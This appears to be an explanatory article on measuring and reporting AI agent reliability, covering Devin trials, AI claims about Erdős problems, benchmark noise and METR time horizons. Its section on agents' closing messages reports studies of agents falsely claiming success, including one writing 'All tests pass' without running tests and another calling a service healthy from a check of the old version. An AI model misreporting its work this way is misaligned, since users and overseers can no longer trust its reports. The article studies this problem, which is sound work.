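Devin succeeded at the first two tasks the three developers gave it, copying data from a Notion database into Google Sheets and building a tracker of planetary positions. If they had stopped there, they would have reported two successes out of two. If the three successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks, the chance of two of them coming first would have been only 1.6%. The early tasks were probably easier, since people tend to start a trial with something small and self-contained. The developers could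 not find a pattern that predicted which later tasks would work.

An engineer at Liquid AI ran a similar test in December 2024. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) reports one full and one partial success in ten tasks, at a cost of $212 in credits. The full success was on the simplest task. Both trials used tasks that the testers happened to need done, so they aren't random samples of programming work either, but both include the failures.

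Four months later, the same engineer was paying $500 a month for Devin. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025), the engineer compares it to having three to five interns, but complains that it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. An agent with a low success rate can therefore still be useful, provided that its failures do little harm and someone checks its work. By 2026, Devin had opened about 161,000 requests to change public code, according to the tracking site Amplifying (2026). That count shows how much people use Devin, but it gives no success rate, because opening a request is only an attempt. The 2024 trials are too old to give a success rate for the current product.

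### Announced solutions and attempted problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website that lists the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI companies and amateurs have been announcing solutions since 2025, and the number of attempts is now known for some of these efforts.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found existing solutions in published papers Bloom didn't know about, that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and that Weil deleted it. Finding lost solutions is still useful, and according to Scientific American, AI tools helped to get about 100 problems marked as solved in the following months. Most of that progress came from such searches, though in many cases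 the models combined known theorems into new solutions.

Someone can run an agent over the whole list and announce only the problems it solves. Terence Tao, a mathematician who keeps a public record of AI contributions to the list, warns that the problems differ enormously in difficulty and that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones, as The Decoder reports. Readers may therefore take "open for 50 years" to mean 50 years of failed attempts, when there may have been hardly any. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao describes the results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

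In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set out to count failures as well as successes. Before any model was tested, Bloom chose the 68 open conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human guidance and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so an accepted proof is correct. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

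Adamczewski and Bloom also describe how Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier run a proof-searching agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then translated into Lean. The agent resolved nine statements, which covered seven problems. Only four of those problems were unambiguously settled, because some problems have several parts or more than one reading.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model had solved ten major problems in mathematics and computer science, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. OpenAI disclosed more in its October release. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems from most areas of mathematics and published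 372 results. OpenAI counts about 234 of those (63%) as full solutions, which is 6% of the problems posed.

| Attempt | Problems tried | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Four other models, one attempt each | 68 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |
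| OpenAI's October 2026 release | about 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9.3% |

These shares can't be used to rank the models, because the lists differ so much in difficulty. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI also corrected the October results, withdrawing three proofs and repairing 14 others within four days, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

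Adamczewski and Bloom let GPT-6 Astra try the 68 conjectures again, sometimes with larger budgets, and it resolved three more (fourth row of the table), including Erdős's problem number 1. It solved two conjectures every time it tried (six out of six and four out of four attempts), one in two of four attempts, and two in one of three attempts each. On 56 of the others, it made 172 attempts and solved none. This looks much more like agent B, which always fails at certain jobs, than like an agent with a small chance of succeeding at every job.

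Reporting only successful attempts also understates what a solution costs. The two successful attempts in the official run cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Including the additional attempts, the total was over $220,000 for five solutions, or about $44,000 each. That may still be cheap for an important theorem, but it is about 200 times the cost of the winning attempt on an easier conjecture.

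### Leaving out the human help

A finished result rarely shows whether someone corrected it. Suppose an agent builds the parking site correctly 30% of the time, and a programmer fixes half of the failures. Then 65% of the sites end up working, but more than half of those needed the programmer's help. Someone who looks only at the finished sites will credit the agent with a 65% success rate.

Small amounts of human help are easy to forget when reporting a success. The engineer at Liquid AI counted one task as a full success because Devin's code could be merged without modification, but had left review comments on it first. In Answer.AI's spreadsheet job, a person had to follow Devin's instructions to set up access to Google's services. Both successes were real and both writers mention the help, but a screenshot of the spreadsheet wouldn't have shown it.

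The instructions behind the mathematical results are usually unpublished. OpenAI reported that most of its October results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), which counts as unaided work. However, Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. A prompt it released for a different proof told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that most of that prompt served to make the model put in enough effort. A person who types one sentence into a chat window shouldn't expect the same result from the same model.

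### Taking a demonstration for a finished product

In early 2026, teams of agents built a web browser and a C compiler, which translates C code into a form a computer can run. Both are large jobs, and a version that works on a few examples is impressive but easy to mistake for one that is nearly complete.

In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, Gorman (2026) describes people making this error when they see agents build a browser that more or less works and conclude that a fully working one must be months away. Gorman, who trains software developers, argues from experience that each tenfold cut in failures is as hard as the one before. The Princeton researchers make a similar argument.

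A browser that displays 90% of pages correctly can look flawless in a demonstration, because the presenter chooses the pages. Someone who opens 50 pages a day will see about five broken ones. At 99%, the same person will see one every two days, which is still too many for most people to switch to it. A compiler's mistakes can be harder to notice, because they may only show up as wrong results in the programs it compiles.

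Answer.AI had a smaller version of this problem when it asked Devin for an example of a custom colour theme. Devin produced a page of buttons that looked right, but the developers found that changing the theme had no effect and that all the colours came from the default theme. Flath recalled being excited at how close Devin's work seemed, then changing more and more of it until starting from scratch would have been quicker.

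### Believing the agent's closing message

The least reliable report of success comes from the agent itself. The First Proof project gave AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. According to The Sociable, the models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently produced proofs for all ten, and two held up when experts reviewed them. Someone who had trusted the models would have reported ten out of ten. (In a second round with four AI systems, at least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.)

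*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 public test runs on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that succeeded τ-bench, by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 1,730 of the runs, the final database was wrong. Advani sorted these failures by looking for fixed phrases in the agent's last message. A run was a "false success" if the agent said it had done the task, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and an honest failure if it said it couldn't help or passed the customer to a person. A hand check of 200 cases agreed with this sorting in 91.5% of them.

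The percentages Advani reports are shares of failed runs, so they can sound worse than they are to someone deciding whether to believe a given message. The last column of this table converts them to show how reliable a claim of success is, assuming that every successful run also ended with one.

| Service desk | Runs | Failures | Failures that the agent reported as success | Claims of success that were false |
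|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

At the airline and retail desks, about one claim of success in nine was false. In the telecom tests, the simulated customer could check the result independently, and false claims almost disappeared. That may explain the difference, but only one service desk worked this way, so Advani treats it as a hypothesis. The models also varied widely. GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, often after reasoning at length about why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

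Advani found an even higher figure, 75.8% of failures, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps such as payments and music. This is weak evidence about current agents because the figure covers models from the GPT-4 generation, and only runs in which the agent recorded a verdict, in setups where agents sometimes admit failure.

The closing message also misleads other models. Advani asked five models in several ways to tell false successes from real ones, and gave some of them the full description of the correct outcome. Given one run of each kind, the best model would have picked out the false success 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models gave credit for confident wording. A simple statistical program based on word patterns did better. When allowed to flag one run in ten for a person to review, the program caught 72% of the false successes, while the best model caught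 13%. Half of the runs the program flagged were fine.

Coding agents in real use make similar mistakes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took a random sample of work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with agents, and compared each report with the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. Their figures imply that roughly 480 of the 2,356 individual claims, or one in five, were contradicted or unsupported.

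An unsupported claim isn't always false, and many of the errors were minor. One agent correctly created four new files but miscounted the total. Other errors would have caused real trouble. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the customer's request was still incomplete. Another reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a check of the previous version. In both cases the tests and checks were real but didn't establish what the agent concluded.

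Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated success. The share among all unfaithful claims may be lower, because users probably notice a feature that doesn't work more readily than a faulty technical explanation. Resolving one of these problems typically took three more messages from the user.

A September study of the same collection, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), measured how much of an agent's work its closing summary covers. It analysed 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, the summary mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A model given only the summary reconstructed about a fifth of the list of actions. Summaries were almost equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to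 change the agent's code.

The typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims. A summary can be short without being at fault, since one that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. But the agent should have done any checking that its summary implies. In one session the agent wrote "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files for text and never run a test.

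Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the log supported each claim in the agents' summaries, then judged 99 of the claims by hand. The model agreed with them only 56% of the time and was far more lenient towards the agent, so they drew no conclusion about how many summaries were false. Their study is evidence that summaries are incomplete, but not that they are dishonest. When agents departed from their original plan, their summaries tended to resemble the plan more than the work, so a summary is probably least informative when something unexpected has happened.

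Agents seem to make fewer false claims of success when they have to look at their result before reporting. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design mechanical parts in CAD software. Among valid parts that agents declared finished without having seen measurements of the final shape, 22 of 120 (18%) were wrong. When agents had to see the measurements first, the figures were 5 of 126 and 4 of 89, about 4% each. Stronger models also made fewer false claims. When agents had a single attempt, the rates were 8% to 10% for the two best models and 31% to 37% for the two weakest.

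Some agents report their work quite honestly. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and harness small programming jobs in which a shortcut would look like a finished solution. In 12 runs each, most combinations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, and two did so twice. An agent that misreported one job in ten would still be fairly likely to have 12 clean runs, but the same result across most of the 14 is better evidence. The jobs were small, so an agent had few ways to misunderstand them. Long sessions give it many more, and most of the mistakes that Yang and colleagues describe look like misunderstandings.

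### Misjudging one's own speed

People who use agents every day see the failures firsthand, but METR's 2025 randomized trial suggests that they can still overestimate how much the tools help. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that the tools had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

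Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 minutes with it. A developer who believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes, rather than 100. Developers have to imagine this figure because they don't do the same task both ways. The trial could measure the time without AI only because it assigned the tools to tasks at random.

This trial had 16 participants using early-2025 tools, so it doesn't show that developers are wrong about their speed today. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from follow-up data that newer models do speed developers up materially. The size of the speedup is unclear because developers tended to opt out, or hold back tasks, when they expected the most help from AI. This selection effect works in the opposite direction and tends to make AI look less helpful.

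### Reports that make agents look worse

A verified success is still evidence of what a system can do, even when it was selected for reporting. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in Erdős's problem number 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every group of members has a different sum. Lean checked the proof. The result shows that an AI system can do research mathematics that experts value, although the success rate on such problems is 3%, so such results should be expected only rarely.

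People also select failures. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time and 2,000 people use it. If users post about 10% of the failures, because they are strange or funny, and only 1% of the successes, readers see 10 reports of failure and 19 of success. About a third of the posts then report a failure, although the agent fails only 5% of the time. Tao told Wong, in *The Edge of Mathematics*, that one large crowd badly wants AI success stories and an equally large crowd wants to dismiss all progress. Both crowds will find plenty of genuine examples.

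Retelling can exaggerate a failure rate as easily as a success rate. TweakTown reported in its headline that Devin failed 85% of its tasks, which is 17 out of 20. Answer.AI counted 14 failures, or 70%, and listed the other three as inconclusive. One of those three tasks was impossible because the hosting service doesn't support what the developers had asked for.

Reports of failure also keep circulating after the models involved are out of use. In late 2026, a developer who quotes METR's 19% slowdown is describing tools from early 2025, and Answer.AI's trial is older still. One score on the Erdős problems went out of date in under two months. When Epoch AI published its benchmark on 1 September 2026, the best model had solved 2 of the 68 conjectures in the official run. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, many in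 OpenAI's October release.

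## How should reliability be tested and reported?

Suppose a tester orders 20 kinds of parking site from an agent, runs each order once, and gets 12 correct sites. The 60% success rate could be off because the 20 kinds may be easier or harder than the sites people usually order, or because the single attempt at each may have been lucky or unlucky. Running the same 20 orders many times reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't make the 20 kinds more representative.

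### Which tasks, and which run

With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

v/M + q/(M × N)

Here v is the variance of p across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the average. Extra attempts shrink only the second term.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with success rates drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks would understate the standard error as 2.5 points. Even unlimited attempts at the same 20 tasks would reduce the correct standard error only to about 7.1 points.

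A tester with a fixed number of attempts should spread them over many tasks. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 attempts when the variance between tasks is about five times the variance between runs. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks. One attempt at each of 400 tasks would nearly halve that lower error, but it would not show how consistently the model completes each task.

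To separate the two kinds of variation, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure from psychology and medicine. It is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks, or v/(v + q). Of the three invented agents that average 60%, agent A has an ICC of 0, agent B of 1 and agent C of 0.375. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, the ICC also gives the chance that one success will be followed by another:

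pass@1 + ICC × (1 − pass@1)

In their example, two agents both average 73%, but one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30. By this formula, the first agent repeats a success 91% of the time and the second 81%. The researchers also ran agents 64 times on each GAIA question. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search averaged 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, so after answering a question correctly once, it would do so again only about 35% of the time. GPT-5 averaged 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63, so it would repeat a correct answer about 79% of the time.

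Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. That seems too strict. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% on every task is obviously better, but its ICC is 0 both before and after.

Researchers often use a bootstrap to put an interval around a score. They draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Each time they draw a task, they must include all its attempts, because those attempts share a goal, tools and environment, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) explains. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the general rule that the unit of resampling should match the unit of variation. The 80 changes in SWE-STEPS came from only six projects, so a fair interval would require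 resampling whole projects and would be wide.

Comparing agents on the same tasks removes some of this uncertainty, because a task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the others. *DeltaScience* (2026) covers 65 scientific tasks with five attempts each. Its bootstrap resampled tasks, keeping all the agents' results on each task together, and distinguished 45 of the 55 pairs of agents.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks with five runs each, reports how many tasks an agent solved at least once and how many it solved in all five runs. It also gives separate intervals for the choice of tasks and for run-to-run noise. Separating them is good practice, because an interval that covers only run-to-run noise can be misleadingly narrow. A reader who wants to know how an agent will do on new tasks needs the interval for the choice of tasks.

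### What a lead of two points means

Most published scores for coding agents come from one run per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such scores vary between runs, using 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks.

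A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the average, had a median of 1.5 points.

Given that median, two single runs typically differ by 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two equally good agents would therefore finish at least 2 points apart about a third of the time, and at least 3 points apart about 16% of the time. A 2-point lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence that the leader is better and poor grounds for switching a company to a new model.

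A developer who ran the benchmark ten times and published the best run would gain about 2.3 points on average without changing the agent. Smaller benchmarks are noisier, and on 100 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many full runs each agent needs for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level:

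| Real difference | Runs per agent at typical noise | Runs per agent at the highest noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

These numbers compare the agents on these 500 tasks, and running the tasks more times doesn't establish which agent would do better on a company's own code.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the noise, but it did change what the researchers were measuring. In one of the harnesses, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Two temperature-zero runs of another model, Qwen3-32B, began with 93 identical tokens. One run then set out to "search for" a piece of code, looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The other set out to "check" the source, searched the whole folder and solved the task.

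The models in the KTH study were well behind the leading ones, whose results may vary less between runs on SWE-bench Verified because they solve most of its tasks. On harder benchmarks, where leading models succeed about half the time, there is no good reason to expect their results to vary less than those in the study.

### How many attempts are enough?

Eight successes in ten attempts is an observed success rate of 80%, compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. This 95% interval uses Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. Even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

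| Result | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

High reliability takes far more attempts to demonstrate. An agent with a 99% success rate has just under a 5% chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495), so showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 successes in a row. If one attempt fails, the tester needs 473 attempts in total. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

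An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass this test only 5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.9% would pass 74% of the time. At the $150 limit that the Center for AI Safety set for Fable 5 on each freelance project, 300 attempts could cost up to $45,000, not including grading.

The tester also has to decide what to repeat. If an agent builds the same parking site 300 times without a failure, that shows only that it can build that site. A company that takes varied orders needs to test the agent on 300 different orders, drawn from the kind its customers send.

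This is much of the reason METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. METR (2026), a note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, but its whole suite has 228. If the tasks were too similar, they could leave out the kind that an agent fails in real use.

The scoring would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks at each length were broken, no agent could score above 98% at any length, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every agent.

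### Changing the wording and breaking the tools

Repeating a task exactly misses much of what goes wrong in real use. Customers phrase the same request differently, and the services an agent depends on sometimes fail. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested both at once, while the Princeton study applied similar stresses separately.

Gupta's benchmark has 20 small tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. A program checks that Bob has a confirmed seat on the $300 flight and not the $500 one. Because only the final booking matters, the same check works however the customer words the request and whatever steps the agent takes.

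Each request had three levels of wording. The first was the original. The second swapped in synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the conditions. The third added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through the request. Tools were set either to work normally or to fail in about 17.5% of calls, with timeouts, refusals for too many requests, incomplete answers, changed formats or out-of-date data.

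Two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each ran in two harnesses. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion also has the agent reflect on its failures. Every combination ran twice, for 480 runs per model.

Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording (5 failures in 160 runs) to 88.1% with the most heavily altered wording (19 failures in 160). Gupta reports that Gemini succeeded on both runs 84% of the time when altered wording was combined with faulty tools. With the most heavily altered wording, ReAct succeeded slightly more often than Reflexion, at 90.0% against 86.3%.

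The drop from rewording is probably real, though its size is uncertain with only 20 tasks. The evidence for differences between types of fault is much weaker. Gupta concludes that rate-limit errors do the most damage, but agents passed 75 of 80 runs with those errors, 77 with a mixture of faults and 79 with timeouts alone. Differences of two to four runs could easily be due to chance.

Gupta also concludes that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20% to 40%, and advises readers to expect 70% to 80% in practice when a benchmark reports 90%. The results don't support this. Even the fall from 96.9% to 84% is only 13 points, and the fault rate was arbitrary. A company would do better to use its own logs to count how often its services fail, then test the agent at that rate.

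Stress tests also need careful wording. Princeton's test replaced "after 11 AM" with "not a morning person", which arguably changed the request. An agent that then booked a 10:30 flight may have made a reasonable guess, but the test would count the agent as unreliable.

### When the test is wrong

Of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, 24 have known faults, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Some have wrong answer keys, some contradict the airline's policy, and others are ambiguous. An agent that follows the policy correctly can fail such a task every time. The most accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard succeeded 58.8% of the time on all 50 tasks. An agent that passed 80% of the sound tasks and 30% of the faulty ones would score 56%.

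Scoring agents on only the 26 sound tasks, as the Princeton study did, is fairer but less precise. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the choice of 26 tasks can contribute a standard error of up to 8 points. The timing of removing faulty tasks also matters, because a developer who has already seen the results can look for faults only in the tasks its own agent failed. Removing the faulty tasks it finds will raise the agent's score, even if the tasks the agent passed are just as faulty.

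Weak tests and leaked answers make agents look better than they are. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests. Many benchmark tasks come from public software projects, so a model may have seen the real solution during training. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. When METR excluded the public tasks, the 50% horizon stayed about the same for most models, but the 80% horizons of most recent models fell. According to METR's January note, developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can grade, so benchmarks made of such tasks tend to overestimate performance on real work.

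If a test rejects 5% of correct results and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the two kinds of error can affect the scores of weak and strong agents differently.

| True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 87.5% |

The same test overstates the weakest agent's performance and understates the strongest's, shrinking the gap between them from 50 points to 37.5. A benchmark that overstates agents' performance can therefore start to understate it as they improve.

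### Comparing agents with people

A fixed threshold such as 80% or 99% ignores how often people fail at the same task. If a hired programmer would get the parking site right on the first try 70% of the time, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time may be a sensible choice. The founder still needs the agent's absolute success rate to know how much checking to do.

METR sets the length of a task using only the times of people who succeeded. In its January note, METR explains that testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But someone who gives up after three hours would have needed more than three hours to finish, so leaving out that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is.

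This has caused a long-running debate on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI. One user, ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting the failed human attempts raised agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as individual testers differ from one another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, an untested bias that could still change the doubling time.

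Others propose dropping fixed thresholds and instead finding the task length up to which an agent succeeds more often than METR's own testers. By this measure, GPT-5 outperformed the testers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon.

The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because its success rate falls with task length at almost the same pace as people's. The fitted human curve estimates that people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. If well-motivated experts would succeed on 50%, the figure for Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes. The idea is reasonable, but it can't give a usable number without better data on human performance.

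The time a task takes humans is also an uneven scale for measuring agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an agent rises steadily with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

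The cleanest way to compare people and agents is to give them the same tasks without telling the graders who did which, as METR did with its maintainers. This takes more work than timing a few people, but it yields a failure rate for both.

### A checklist, applied to a real claim

In March 2026, Cotra wrote that METR had estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The table lists what a trustworthy claim about an agent should include and shows how this estimate compares. The details come mostly from METR's public explanation of its method.

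| What to report | Why | The 12-hour claim |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, including failures and discarded runs | Dropping failures can raise any rate | Six attempts per task. METR restarts runs when its own software breaks |
| Tasks fixed in advance | Otherwise testers can choose tasks that suit the agent | Yes. METR sets up the agent on a separate, smaller set of tasks |
| Model, harness and budget | Each can change the score by several points or more | METR names the model, chooses a harness for it, and limits time and text |
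| pass@1 with pass^k, and an interval | An average hides inconsistency, and small samples mislead | 50% and 80% horizons with a 95% interval, but no pass^k |
| Human help | A corrected result isn't unaided work | None during an attempt |
| The external check | Weak tests pass bad work | Automatic scoring, with people reviewing suspicious runs |
| The cost of failures | The same rate can be fine for one job and useless for another | Not stated |

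The claim does well on most of these points, and METR publishes its raw data, so other people can check it for inconsistency. Restarts are a possible weak spot. A crashed run should count against the agent if the agent caused the crash, but not if METR's software did. Whoever classifies the crashes should follow a rule written before the runs start.

METR can't supply the last item, because the cost of a failure depends on the user. A programmer with good tests whose 12-hour job fails has lost some computing time and perhaps a day. If the founder's agent charges 300 drivers twice and reports that everything went well, the founder will have to issue refunds and handle complaints, and will probably lose some customers.

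A fuller claim would be that, working without human help on METR's self-contained software tasks, Opus 4.6 should succeed about half the time when the task takes a skilled newcomer 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours) and about 80% of the time when it takes them 70 minutes.
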